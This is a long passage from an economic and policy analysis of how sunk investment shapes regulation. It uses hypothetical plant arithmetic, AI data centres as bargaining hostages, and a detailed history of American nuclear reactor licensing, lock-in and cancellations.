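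Technologies that need frequent renewal give investors this leverage at each renewal. Suppose a plant's first equipment costs 60 and wears out halfway through the plant's life, when the firm must spend another 40 to replace it. If the firm does so, the plant will earn 60 after running costs over its remaining years. A rule that costs more than 20 over those years would lead the firm to close the plant instead. This may help explain Kobrin's results. Eden and colleagues write that a company can keep its bargaining power by supplying the country with a stream of new investment and technology, which a copper mine does not require to the same degree.

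**The public shares the losses.** Suppose the firm put in 20 of its own money and borrowed the other 80. With the filter, the plant earns only 60 towards the debt, so the owners lose their 20 and the lenders lose 20 of their 80. The plant keeps running, probably under new owners, because it still earns more than it costs to run.

If the state has guaranteed the loan, it pays 20 and prevents 80 of smoke damage, so the filter is still worthwhile. But suppose each unit the lenders lose costs the rest of the economy another 5, because troubled lenders stop lending. The wider damage is then 100, and the filter does more harm than good. The government can safely impose a rule costing at most 40, which wipes out the owners but costs the lenders nothing. Borrowing has lowered that limit from 120 to 40, though the plant and its smoke have not changed.

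Announcing that there will be no rescue doesn't solve this. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that helping victims is desirable after a flood, and that the public knows from experience that policymakers think so. Investors who expect a rescue have less reason to avoid risky projects. They are also safer when many others take the same risk, like householders on a flood plain. Governments have not said clearly whether they would rescue the lenders behind AI, and investors may draw their own conclusions.

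Losses can also reach the public through suppliers and jobs. Douglas Bennett and Kenneth Sharpe studied foreign car makers in Mexico in 1979 and found the reverse of Vernon's sequence. According to Eden and colleagues, the Mexican government was strongest when the companies wanted to enter its market, and the companies gained bargaining power once they had built strong relationships with local suppliers and customers. Although their factories were sunk capital, much of the Mexican economy had a stake in them by then.

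A state that invests its own money bears the losses directly. *AI's Political Impact* discusses governments that build domestic data centres to reduce their dependence on foreign companies. A commercial developer who meets local opposition can build in another country, but a government that has made the project a matter of national sovereignty has to stay, face the protesters and pay for any delay. Because that government also regulates the project, its own investment constrains it as a regulator.

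If the law requires the government to pay the firm the full 60 that the filter costs, the government still gains 20 by requiring it, because the filter prevents 80 of damage. If the smoke did only 50 of damage, the government would not require the filter. Compensation therefore blocks rules whose benefits are smaller than their costs to the investor, while other rules go ahead at public expense. A government short of cash may also drop some rules whose benefits exceed their costs.

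The way the law calculates compensation can determine whether a ban is worthwhile. Suppose a plant cost 100 to build and closing it would lose the owner 120 in income. A ban that prevents 110 of damage is worthwhile if the government must repay the money spent, but not if it must pay for the lost income. Paying for lost income also gives a firm a reason to build a plant it is certain the government will ban, because it can spend 100 and collect 120.

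Chile nationalised the mines of two American copper companies in 1971, on very different terms. In Theodore Moran's study of the industry, as Eden and colleagues recount it, Kennecott had built alliances inside Chile and abroad and received nearly full compensation, while Anaconda had no allies inside the country and received nothing. The comparison is unusually good because the government, industry and year were the same, though it covers only two companies. Kennecott's alliances left Chile able to nationalise its mines but made doing so far more expensive.

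Legal protection is often a response to Vernon's problem. Investors who expect to lose bargaining power once they build ask for guarantees first, and a government that wants their money has a reason to agree. The government's future power over sunk capital can therefore lead it to give up some of that power at the start, when the investor is strongest and nobody knows much about the harms. The government would usually do better to promise compensation for rule changes than to promise never to change the rules, because it could still change them if it paid.

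### Was there a better alternative?

Liebowitz and Margolis, the economists who questioned the keyboard story, hold that lock-in matters only if people gave up a better alternative they could have afforded. Suppose a clean design for the plant would have cost 110 to build, with the same revenue and running costs. It would have earned its owners 10 and harmed nobody. The smoky plant, even with its filter, leaves the country 40 worse off than building nothing, so choosing it over the clean design cost the country 50.

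Yet once the smoky plant is built, the country should keep it, because keeping it and fitting the filter is worth 60, while building the clean plant now would be worth 10. By Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, this is a harmful lock-in only if somebody could have known about the smoke when the firm chose the design.

Their standard rules out much of what people call lock-in, including the many cases where critics describe the drawbacks of the chosen technology but never estimate the cost of the alternative. There is also a risk of using lock-in to explain too much. Writing about fossil fuels, Gui and Dai (2026) ask in *Power Couple?* why transitions occur at all if lock-in dominates.

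Pierson replies that politics lacks the competition that corrects mistakes in markets. This explains why a political mistake could last a long time, but it doesn't establish that any particular policy was a mistake, so the critics can fairly ask for an example.

The flood plain comes closer to meeting their test. The government knew about the floods and could have prevented the problem with a law against building there, which would presumably have cost much less than the levees. Kydland and Prescott also explain that it might fail to pass such a law because nothing makes future officials consider how their expected decisions affect what people build today. They offer the flood plain as an illustration, though, without data on a real river.

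### Data centres as hostages

*AI's Political Impact* applies Vernon's theory to data centres and chip factories, which require large investments in particular places. Once a company has finished building, the host government can raise the tax rate it promised, reopen the terms for land or power, require data to stay in the country or, in extreme cases, seize the site. Companies that foresee this may make shorter commitments and pass on fewer skills. They fear sudden changes rather than regulation itself, since firms often invest in heavily regulated industries.

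The same chapter contains an argument closer to Lindblom's. Switching costs are high throughout the AI supply chain, so the possibility that a company will scale back or leave is credible even if it never threatens to. A government may therefore have power over a company's building but still depend on the company for its services.

The chapter's examples of concessions so far were all offered before construction. India has announced a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud providers and data centre operators, and Uzbekistan offers tax exemptions and cheaper electricity. These examples don't help us choose between the theories, because Vernon and Lindblom would both expect investors to be strong before they build anything. A better test will come if a later Indian government wants the tax revenue before 2047.

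Customers have sunk costs too, and these can weaken regulation without any threat from an investor. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an AI vendor, an organisation that uses its system, and a regulator who needs evidence to impose penalties. If switching to another vendor is expensive, the organisation can do little with evidence of a fault, so it monitors the system less. The regulator then sees less evidence, and the vendor spends less on preventing harm.

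In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, cutting the index of switching costs from 9 to 1 lowers the chance of harm from 37 to 27 per cent. Adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero, because the regulator no longer depends on the user for evidence. The size of these effects depends on numbers chosen for illustration, but the model suggests that a regulator could have full legal power over a company's sunk assets and still not know when to use it.

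Data centres resemble copper mines in that nobody can move the building, and high-technology manufacturing in that their owners keep buying new equipment. The second resemblance probably matters more while the companies are expanding, because a government that wants another data centre has to be careful how it treats existing ones. If construction slowed, Vernon's theory would become more relevant, and governments would probably demand more from the owners of existing sites. They might still hold back if domestic banks and pension funds had financed those sites.

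## How did early money shape the design and licensing of American reactors?

American nuclear power has a long record to compare with these theories. Taxpayers paid for the early research, private companies then built most of the plants, and for twenty years one agency both promoted and regulated the industry. Congress created that agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), in 1946. Its main task was making nuclear weapons, and the law gave the government a monopoly that ruled out private nuclear power stations.

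### One agency, two jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave companies access to technical data, let them own reactors under licence and made a private nuclear industry a national goal. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) now had to promote the industry and protect the public from its hazards, while continuing to make nuclear weapons. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999*, calls these duties in many respects "inseparable and incompatible". The AEC had the laboratories and most of the experts. When congressional staff later considered a separate safety agency, they advised against it because qualified people would be too hard to recruit.

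Hardly anyone had invested in nuclear power at this point, and forecasts showed no immediate need for it. The urgency came mostly from fear of falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union. Commissioner Thomas Murray spoke of a "nuclear power race" in 1953, and another commissioner, Willard Libby, worried in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" would kill the industry before it got started. Rivalry was therefore a cause of both the early funding and some of the early leniency.

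The AEC also needed the companies to spend. Under a programme announced in January 1955, the AEC would do research for new reactors in its laboratories and waive fuel charges for seven years, while utilities paid for construction. In 1956 Congress narrowly rejected a bill ordering the AEC to build six pilot plants itself. If private firms held back, the bill's supporters could try again. The companies' influence came from money they had not yet spent, much as in Lindblom's account of business power.

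Federal spending was nonetheless large. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a report for the Energy Department, puts the AEC's spending on civilian power reactor research between 1954 and 1972 at $12.7 billion in 2010 dollars.

### The liability cap

Research money left open who would pay for a catastrophic accident. Private insurers formed pools that could offer about $60 million of cover per reactor. No other American industry had ever obtained more than $15 million, but utilities and manufacturers still thought the amount too small. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover and limited the owner's liability to the combined amount. Senator Clinton Anderson, a former insurance executive, chose the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily, according to Walker, because nobody could reliably estimate the damage.

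Two companies used plants they had already begun or planned to press their case. Consolidated Edison said it would build its Indian Point plant near New York but would not load the fuel without a solution. General Electric threatened to stop work on the Dresden plant in Illinois. Under Vernon's theory, a company with a half-built plant should be in a weak bargaining position, but these firms had leverage because they still had money to spend and the government wanted many more reactors.

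It is less clear that the industry would have stopped. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) reports that the head of Consolidated Edison told Congress in 1955 that the lack of insurance would not hold up his company's project, because he expected insurers to find an answer within a few years. An expert panel advised in January 1956 that federal insurance should be a last resort.

The liability cap may have been worth more to the industry than the research budget. Gillespie and colleagues use the lowest of several estimates, about $14 billion up to 2005 in 2010 dollars. Another estimate, covering only the years to 1990, is $233 billion. The estimates differ so much because they depend on the probability and cost of accidents that have almost never happened. The $14 billion also built up over a much longer period than the research budget, so it doesn't show how much the cap mattered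 to a utility in 1957. Congress intended the cap to be temporary but has kept extending it.

Anderson also used the bill to tighten the licensing process. He added clauses that gave a permanent legal basis to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the AEC's panel of outside safety experts. The clauses also made the committee's reports public and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked these changes but accepted them because it feared losing the insurance, which the industry needed.

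### How light water got ahead

In 1955 engineers were studying about a hundred kinds of reactor. By the second United Nations conference on atomic energy in 1958, only twelve remained in serious contention (Di Nucci, 2019, *From Military to Early Civilian Applications*). Most designs need a moderator, a material that slows the neutrons released by splitting atoms, and a coolant to carry the heat away. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. Competing designs included reactors moderated by heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and reactors moderated by graphite and cooled by gas or liquid sodium.

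In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, the economist Robin Cowan (1990) applies Arthur's model of increasing returns to the victory of light water and traces that victory to the United States Navy. Admiral Hyman Rickover needed a compact reactor for submarines and chose pressurised water before his studies of the alternatives were complete. Westinghouse built the reactor, which went into the submarine *Nautilus* in 1954. General Electric built a sodium-cooled reactor for the *Seawolf*, but it had problems. By the end of 1960 the navy had launched 13 nuclear ships and had 33 more under construction, so the two companies had far more experience with light water than anyone had with any other type of reactor.

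The navy's choice then passed into civilian use. When plans for a nuclear aircraft carrier were in doubt, Rickover proposed a power station as a fallback to keep the reactor work going. The AEC wanted more research first but lost the argument, and the station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957.

Cowan cites an estimate that the experience of completing a first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12 per cent, and that completing a second cut it by another 4 per cent. Subsidies widened light water's lead. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy set aside $20 million in 1962 for large light-water plants, and American aid for reactors in Europe covered only designs already tested in the United States. European orders reassured American utilities, whose own orders then reassured the Europeans. In Cowan's account, the rival designs were ready for the market only after light water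 had become entrenched.

The learning effect alone looks too small to support this argument. Two completed plants would make the next about 16 per cent cheaper, and a government that preferred another design could have paid that difference. Subsidies and buyers' confidence must explain much of the outcome.

### Was light water the worse choice?

Cowan calls a technology superior if, in hindsight, society would have gained most had it dominated the market. His evidence includes load factors, which measure a plant's actual output as a share of the most it could produce. Up to 1987, heavy-water reactors had a higher average load factor than light-water reactors. The gap is smaller when country averages are compared, because light-water reactors did extremely well in Belgium and Sweden, but the heavy-water average is still higher. British gas-cooled reactors had also been more reliable than other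 types since the mid-1980s. These figures do not account for differences in regulation, so a strict regulator that often shut plants down could make a good design look bad.

Nobody could have picked the winner from the cost estimates of the time. Cowan reports a set from 1954, in mills (tenths of a cent) per kilowatt-hour:

| Design | Estimated cost of electricity |
|---|---|
| Boiling water (a light-water type) | 6.4 |
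| Fast breeder | 6.5 |
| Pressurised water (a light-water type) | 6.8 |
| Sodium-graphite | 10.3 |

The engineer who compiled the figures warned that even the gap between 6.4 and 10.3 might fall within the margin of error. The people choosing therefore did not know of a better option, so this was hardly a harmful lock-in by Liebowitz and Margolis's standard.

Gillespie and colleagues find that light water was the most economical and reliable reactor type in the AEC's own experiments and demonstration plants, and they dispute that it won through a head start alone. The sodium-graphite plant at Hallam, Nebraska, had equipment failures, and the AEC gave up on the design in 1964. It had dropped organic-cooled reactors a year earlier, after long delays at a plant in Piqua, Ohio. Heavy-water projects also ran late.

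This evidence is weaker than it looks because both accounts predict it. A design with years of naval work behind it should outperform newcomers in early trials even if the newcomers have more potential. To tell the accounts apart, we would need to know whether Hallam's faults came from the basic design or from inexperience. Gillespie and colleagues note that the plant differed significantly from the successful experiment it was supposed to commercialise, which suggests that inexperience played some part.

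A third explanation is that officials made the decisive choice. *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?* (Rofer, 2015) points to Milton Shaw, the AEC official who reorganised reactor research in the late 1960s. Rofer worked at the Los Alamos laboratory when its reactor division suddenly closed. By the time of Shaw's reorganisation, however, utilities had already ordered dozens of light-water plants, so his decisions came too late to explain why light water won the market. They may explain why the alternatives received so little further research.

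Light-water reactors also influenced licensing rules. John Lindberg argues in Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, that the requirements developed alongside these reactors and now make other designs harder to approve, particularly where regulators follow the detailed American approach. The choice of technology therefore limited governance options without anyone lobbying for that result.

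### Plants at a fixed price

The large orders began when manufacturers offered "turnkey" contracts, under which the manufacturer designs and builds the whole plant, takes it through licensing and hands it over at a fixed price, bearing any cost overrun itself. In December 1963 General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey on these terms for $132 per kilowatt of capacity, with no AEC subsidy. Coal plants cost between $110 and $160 per kilowatt, and nuclear fuel was cheaper than coal.

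General Electric and Westinghouse sold 13 plants this way between December 1962 and mid-1966, according to *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978). Both companies lost heavily. By one estimate, which Montgomery and Quirk treat as an educated guess, utilities paid $1.25 billion for plants that cost $2.33 billion to build. On those figures, the manufacturers paid 46 per cent of the cost, a far bigger discount than Cowan's learning effect could have produced.

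The discount ended in 1966, but the orders did not. Utilities ordered another 44 plants without a fixed price in the following year and a half, according to Gillespie and colleagues. Montgomery and Quirk's figures show how quickly the orders arrived, and how much longer utilities then had to wait for permission to build:

| Year | 1965 | 1966 | 1967 | 1968 | 1969 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
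| Reactors ordered | 7 | 21 | 31 | 16 | 8 | 15 |
| Average wait for a construction permit, in months, for applications made that year | 8 | 12 | 14 | 27 | 24 | 38 |

Buyers had almost no experience to guide them. About 45 utilities had ordered or built nuclear plants before Oyster Creek started up in late 1969. In 1968, the average reactor on order was more than four times as large as any light-water reactor that had run for a full year. Plants bought without fixed prices eventually cost two or three times as much as the fixed-price turnkey plants.

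Utilities had several reasons to buy the first nuclear plants. The plants protected them against rising coal prices and seemed clean. They also needed a lot of capital, and the rules on electricity prices let utilities earn more profit when they had more capital invested. The same rules let utilities pass cost increases on to customers, so they had less reason to be cautious. Another popular explanation is that the manufacturers sold the first plants cheaply to get customers committed, but Montgomery and Quirk doubt this because wages and licensing costs began to rise sharply only after the low-price offer had ended, and the manufacturers had no special knowledge of what was coming.

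Permits came more slowly as orders grew, although we might expect them to come faster if large commitments made the regulator more compliant. The delay began before the Calvert Cliffs court decision of 1971 widened the reviews to environmental questions, and Montgomery and Quirk blame most of the early delay on a shortage of reviewers. The delay is therefore poor evidence that the AEC had become stricter, but it shows that a building boom can slow licensing.

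### A permit to build near Detroit

A dispute over one reactor had already raised the question of whether the AEC could refuse a plant that somebody had paid for. In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, applied to build a fast breeder at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit and 30 from Toledo. A fast breeder turns ordinary uranium into plutonium, and this one would make about 1.2 times as much nuclear fuel as it used. An experimental AEC breeder had melted down the year before.

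The AEC's safety advisers reported privately that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public. While the application was pending, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional committee that the company had already spent $8 million and that he would attend the ground-breaking on 8 August. The AEC refused to show the advisers' report to the governor of Michigan.

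On 2 August the commissioners voted three to one to issue a conditional construction permit, with Murray against. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that they would not ordinarily issue one before they were satisfied about safety, but said that waiting might delay "a very important program".

The permit was possible because licensing had two steps. A company first obtained permission to build, then applied for permission to operate once the plant was ready. Three trade unions challenged the permit. After long hearings, the AEC reaffirmed it in 1959. The agency found "reasonable assurance" that a reactor of this general type could operate safely at the site, and left the final safety finding until later. In 1960 an appeals court sided with the unions, holding that the AEC needed the same degree of certainty before construction as before operation, and "compelling reasons" for putting a reactor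 near a large city.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, found that Congress had plainly intended a step-by-step procedure. At the first step, the AEC's regulations required only reasonable assurance about the general type of reactor, which made sense when designs were changing quickly and engineers might solve problems during construction. Congress's atomic energy committee had heard about the practice many times and never objected. Neither the Act nor the regulations mentioned compelling reasons.

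Brennan thought the unions' deeper worry was that the AEC could not be trusted to ignore an enormous investment when it made its final decision. The government and the company both conceded that the law forbade the AEC to consider the investment at all. Brennan wrote that the company was building at its own risk and might never receive an operating licence. He had good evidence that Congress intended this, because in 1954 it left the bill unchanged after industry witnesses, including one for the company's own predecessors, complained that a firm might spend large sums on a reactor and then be unable to run it. The unions could also contest the operating licence, and the reactor would have to pass a public hearing at each step towards full power. The Court would not assume that the AEC would exceed its powers.

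Justice William Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, thought the AEC had to make the safety finding before construction. Once millions had been invested, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". He attributed this partly to the wish to save the investment and partly to the agency's concern for its reputation: "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'" He cited Senator Hubert Humphrey, who had warned in 1954 that a construction permit would put the AEC under "considerable pressure" to grant the licence. Humphrey had withdrawn an amendment on the subject after the bill's manager assured him that a permit and a licence were equivalent. Douglas thought the assurance covered safety findings, while Brennan thought the two senators were discussing only hearings and other procedures.

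### Was Douglas right?

The AEC let the Fermi 1 reactor operate, and it started up in 1963. Part of its core melted in 1966. It restarted in 1970 and closed for good in 1972. According to Gillespie and colleagues, continuing safety and technical problems kept it from ever entering commercial operation.

The accident suggests that the advisers had been right to worry, but it does not show why the AEC granted the licence. The commissioners may have wanted to protect the investment, or they may have honestly concluded that the reactor was safe enough. The clearest favouritism came in 1956, when the company had spent only $8 million, and Vance explained it in terms of the national programme. The investment did not save the reactor, and the company lost its money, much as Brennan had said it might.

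Montgomery and Quirk's licensing data show that the AEC approved practically everything, whether a plant was only proposed or already under construction. If sunk money created the momentum, the AEC should have been noticeably tougher on the proposals. Of 91 reactors whose owners applied for construction permits between 1963 and 1970, 90 had obtained one by September 1976, and the owner of the other had cancelled it. All 41 reactors whose owners applied for operating licences between 1964 and 1970 had obtained one by the same date.

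These totals leave out any changes the AEC demanded, and companies may never have submitted their worst ideas. Still, they suggest that the AEC was generally ready to approve reactors, which its promotional role would explain even if no capital had been sunk. They fit Douglas's remark about white elephants better than his remark about millions invested. But because so few proposals failed, nobody can tell how the AEC would have treated a finished plant it seriously doubted.

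Public opposition did stop some plants early. Walker says protests played a vital role in ending plans in 1963 and 1964 for reactors at Ravenswood, in the middle of New York City, and Bodega Bay, California, near the San Andreas fault. Neither project had a finished reactor waiting for a licence, so their owners had much less to lose than the owners of Fermi 1.

### What could the government still decide in 1970?

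The Price-Anderson Act had removed one option by barring accident victims from suing a reactor's owner for more than a set amount. Congress set this cap to attract investment, before the industry had spent most of its money. It could have repealed the cap for future plants, but manufacturers had said they would not sell reactors without it.

Changing to a different type of reactor was still legal but had become more expensive. An alternative would have needed years of research and several costly first plants, and the AEC had stopped supporting some of the candidates. The AEC could also still legally refuse to license a finished plant, as the Supreme Court had confirmed, but refusal became more expensive as the plant's owner spent more.

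Other decisions came late. For a typical plant whose owner applied in 1966, almost six years passed between the construction permit and the operating licence, so the AEC made its final safety finding when the plant was nearly complete. Congress did not separate the regulator from the promoter until 1974. Its staff had cited a shortage of experts as the reason for keeping them together, which had little to do with protecting investments.

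Halting further growth would have been easier than it might appear from these figures. At the end of 1970 the country had 15 commercial reactors in operation and another 85 between application and full service. Of those 85, 27 were still waiting for a construction permit. Rejecting those 27 applications would have wasted design work and disrupted the utilities' plans, but nobody would have had to abandon a half-built reactor.

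## Why did nuclear regulation tighten after the money was spent, and who paid?

American nuclear power in the 1970s shows that invested capital does not reliably protect an industry from regulation. Utilities had ordered 131 reactors by the end of 1971, and the agency that licensed them also had a duty to promote them, yet courts and regulators imposed stricter requirements. New orders stopped after 1978, and utilities had cancelled 100 reactors by the end of 1982. The money already spent still made a difference, since most reactors that were well under construction eventually opened.

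### The Calvert Cliffs ruling

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) took effect on 1 January 1970. It required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions and to list any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a project would involve. The AEC had maintained that it had no authority over harms other than radiation, such as damage from the warm water that reactors discharge. Its new rules still kept environmental questions out of any hearing announced before March 1971, because it feared that delays would cause power shortages.

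Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction in Maryland, challenged these rules. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), the D.C. Circuit ruled against the AEC on all four disputed points. The last point concerned plants that had a construction permit but no operating licence. The AEC had agreed to collect environmental reports on these plants, but until construction was complete, it would not act on the reports or consider changing the plans, halting work or backfitting (requiring changes to a facility already built or approved).

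The judges thought that reviewing a plant after it was finished would be "a hollow exercise". Either the owner would have to pay a great deal to alter it or the public would have to tolerate the damage, and they expected the public to tolerate it. Justice Douglas had made much the same argument in his dissent over the reactor near Detroit. The Supreme Court's majority in that case had relied on the AEC's restraint, but the D.C. Circuit instead moved the review to a stage when changes were still affordable.

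The ruling left the final decision to the AEC. The agency had to weigh environmental harm seriously, but it could still approve a damaging plant if it found the benefits greater. The courts would overturn only an arbitrary judgement.

### How much did a half-built plant count for?

A few months after the ruling, the magazine Resources counted 97 reactors whose applications the AEC would have to reconsider, about a third of them already under construction. It asked whether any environmental argument, radiation aside, could outweigh the cost of abandoning a $300 million plant that was 90 per cent complete.

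Suppose the plant would cost $300 million to build and earn $350 million over its life after running costs. Before construction, environmental harm worth more than $50 million would have justified rejecting it. Once $270 million had been spent, the harm would have to exceed $320 million to justify stopping it. But the AEC could still require a $40 million cooling tower, because the owner would do better to pay for it than to abandon the plant. As with the hypothetical factory and its filter, the money already spent would protect the plant mainly from a ban.

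The AEC's decisions roughly fit this arithmetic. In November 1971 it let construction at Calvert Cliffs continue during the new review. According to Resources, it did so because continuing would do little environmental harm and stopping would be very expensive given the money already spent. In 1972 Congress gave the AEC about a year in which it could issue temporary operating licences without an environmental review, which helped plants that were ready to run.

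It is hard to say how much of this leniency came from the investment, because officials also feared blackouts. Nuclear plants that were not yet running made up 16 per cent of the reserve capacity planned for the summer of 1972.

### Why did the rules get stricter?

In 1974 Congress split the AEC, giving its research work to a new energy agency and its regulatory work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had no duty to promote the industry. The split can't explain the first slowdown in licensing, because the average wait for a construction permit peaked at nearly 38 months for applications made in 1970 and fell to 24 months for those made in 1972, according to Cohen's *Innovation and Atomic Energy*.

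Experience running reactors was probably a more important cause. The US Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) notes that operating plants had revealed many unforeseen safety problems. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that damaged the cables of several safety systems. The NRC later wrote fire-protection rules that applied to plants already operating. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the NRC issued no operating licences for ten months and made approved evacuation plans a condition of licensing.

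These changes fit Vernon's theory in that sunk investment made them easier to impose. A utility that had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a reactor would usually pay for better fire barriers, particularly if it could pass the cost on to its customers. But the governments Vernon described raised their demands because they wanted a larger share of the profits, while the pressure for stricter nuclear rules came from accidents, lawsuits and a new environmental law.

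Critics think the regulators went too far. In *Nuclear Power*, a paper for a free-market research institute, Bradley (2026) blames "activist regulation" for some of the delays and cost overruns, and describes a ratchet that left the country with over-engineered and overpriced plants. Bradley also thinks the government had pushed the technology too quickly. Subsidies encouraged utilities to order ever larger reactors before they had much experience with small ones, and the cap on accident liability left safety standards to federal officials, when insurers might otherwise have set them.

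Cohen defends the regulators. She studied licensing cases from 1966 to 1978 and found that delays came mainly from NRC staff working through real uncertainties about safety. Opponents who tried to hold up a permit with procedural tricks mostly failed. In her thesis, *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants* (1979), she concluded that members of the public who joined licensing cases could not force major design changes, although some of the delays they caused added as much as 10 per cent to a plant's cost.

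In her figures, estimates of how much a month's delay added to construction costs range from a third of one per cent to over two-thirds. The average wait grew by about 25 months between the 1966 and 1970 applications, which would have made a plant roughly 8 to 17 per cent more expensive. That increase is substantial, but much smaller than the gap between the turnkey plants and the later plants bought without a fixed price, which cost two or three times as much.

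The critics' better argument is that the NRC demanded changes after construction had begun, which could force workers to tear out finished pipes and cables. Waiting times for permits do not capture the cost of that rework. Bradley and Cohen, who disagree on other points, both describe the technology as still experimental. If utilities had ordered fewer reactors before learning how the first ones performed, fewer unfinished plants would have needed changes, so some of the later strictness was a consequence of the early rush.

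### Why did utilities cancel so many reactors?

The Energy Information Administration counted every order and cancellation:

| Year | 1972 | 1973 | 1974 | 1975 | 1976 | 1977 | 1978 | 1979 | 1980 | 1981 | 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors ordered | 38 | 41 | 28 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reactors cancelled | 7 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 1 | 10 | 14 | 8 | 16 | 6 | 18 |

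The first cancellations, seven of them, came in 1972. Orders collapsed between 1974 and 1975, four years before Three Mile Island, so the accident cannot have started the decline. The 100 cancelled reactors made up 45 per cent of the nuclear capacity utilities had ordered, and about $10 billion had gone into them.

Utilities cited lower forecasts of demand growth more often than any other reason, for about half of the cancelled reactors. Until 1972, forecasters expected peak demand to grow by about 7 per cent a year or more, which would double it in a decade. After the 1973 oil embargo, electricity prices rose and the economy slowed. By 1982, regional forecasts ranged from 1.8 to 4.2 per cent a year. At 3 per cent, demand grows by only about a third in ten years.

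Financing had also become more expensive. Utilities cited financing problems for 44 reactors. Yields on new A-rated utility bonds rose from 4.7 per cent in 1965 to 13.4 per cent in 1980. Utilities' share prices also fell below the book value of their assets, so selling new shares to pay for a reactor hurt existing shareholders.

Changing or uncertain regulation was the third most common reason utilities gave for cancelling reactors. They cited it for just under 40 reactors, never as the only reason. The Energy Information Administration judged that regulation was not a sufficient reason by itself, but that it could tip the balance by lengthening construction and raising costs. Utilities had a strong incentive to blame regulators for their own bad forecasts, yet they cited demand more often, which suggests that demand mattered more.

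The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, helps to separate these causes. It could borrow easily, yet it cancelled four reactors in 1982 because it no longer expected to need them soon. But weak demand also affected fossil-fuel plants, and utilities cancelled only about 23,000 megawatts of those in the same period, against 110,000 megawatts of nuclear plants. They cancelled more nuclear capacity because reactors cost more and took longer to build, and regulation contributed to both the cost and the delay.

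Sunk costs clearly influenced which reactors the utilities gave up. Construction had started on only 18 of the 100 they cancelled, and none of those was more than 27 per cent complete. By contrast, 47 reactors approved before 1977 opened in the late 1970s and the 1980s, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*. Utilities had good reason to finish a plant once they had spent most of the money.

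Even so, owners sometimes gave up on a nuclear plant that was nearly finished. According to the trade magazine POWER (2018), the owners of the Zimmer plant in Ohio converted it to coal in 1984, when it was 97 per cent complete and had cost $1.6 billion. The NRC had stopped safety-related work there in 1982 because of widespread failures in quality control, so Zimmer is better evidence of bad construction than of shifting rules. Consumers Power abandoned its Midland plant in Michigan in 1986 after spending $4 billion. Buildings there had begun to sink into poorly compacted soil.

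### Who paid for the abandoned plants?

State commissions set electricity prices, so they largely decided who bore the losses. The Energy Information Administration examined cancellations at 21 sites and found that commissions had usually chosen a compromise. The utility could recover its spending from customers in instalments, typically over ten years, but earned no return on the unpaid balance. A utility that lost $100 million would collect $10 million a year. If money earns 10 per cent, those payments are worth about $61 million at the start.

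The utility could also deduct the loss from its taxable income, which passed part of the bill to taxpayers. The study estimated how the cost of a typical cancelled plant would be divided:

| Recovery period | Investors | Customers | Taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 13% | 65% | 22% |
| 10 years | 28% | 30% | 43% |
| 20 years | 38% | 6% | 56% |

Investors paid less than half in every case, but they still lost money. *The economic consequences of regulatory accounting in the nuclear power industry* found that share prices fell when utilities announced they were abandoning a plant.

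When the public shares a company's losses, the government can become reluctant to cause them, but the company can also abandon its investment more easily because it bears less of the loss. Sharing losses made it easier for utilities to stop building nuclear plants, and the Energy Information Administration thought the tax deduction encouraged them to cancel plants at a later stage than they otherwise would have.

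Commissions in North Carolina, Oklahoma and Massachusetts were more generous. They allowed a return on part of the unrecovered money because they feared that the companies would otherwise be too weak to serve their customers. The companies benefited because the public still needed their service, which is close to Lindblom's argument.

Other states refused to make customers pay at all. Pennsylvania law barred utilities from charging for plants that were not "used and useful", and Duquesne Light, which had put about $35 million into four cancelled reactors, argued that this took its property without compensation. In *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law. It held that the Constitution protected the utility against prices that were unfair overall but did not entitle it to recover every sensible investment, and the disputed sum was less than one per cent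 of its revenue. The Court warned that a state might violate the Constitution if it kept switching methods of setting prices so that investors bore the losses from bad investments but were denied the gains from good ones.

Publicly owned utilities have no shareholders to absorb a loss. Six of their reactors accounted for $4.2 billion of the $10 billion spent on cancelled plants. In April 1983 the Energy Information Administration wrote that these utilities had to charge their customers for the loss or default on their bonds, and that a default might ruin their ability to borrow.

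The Washington Public Power Supply System defaulted in July 1983 on $2.25 billion of bonds for two reactors it had cancelled the year before. Bondholders had relied on contracts in which local utilities promised to pay for the reactors whether or not they ever ran, but Washington's Supreme Court ruled that the state's utilities had never had the authority to make that promise. Bondholders later recovered part of their money through lawsuits.

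### Separate rules for existing plants

The industry won legal protection for existing reactors. Utilities complained that NRC staff kept demanding changes without showing that they were worthwhile. The GAO, Congress's audit office, found that utilities and the NRC could not agree on what counted as a backfit, and that senior managers needed to review such demands properly.

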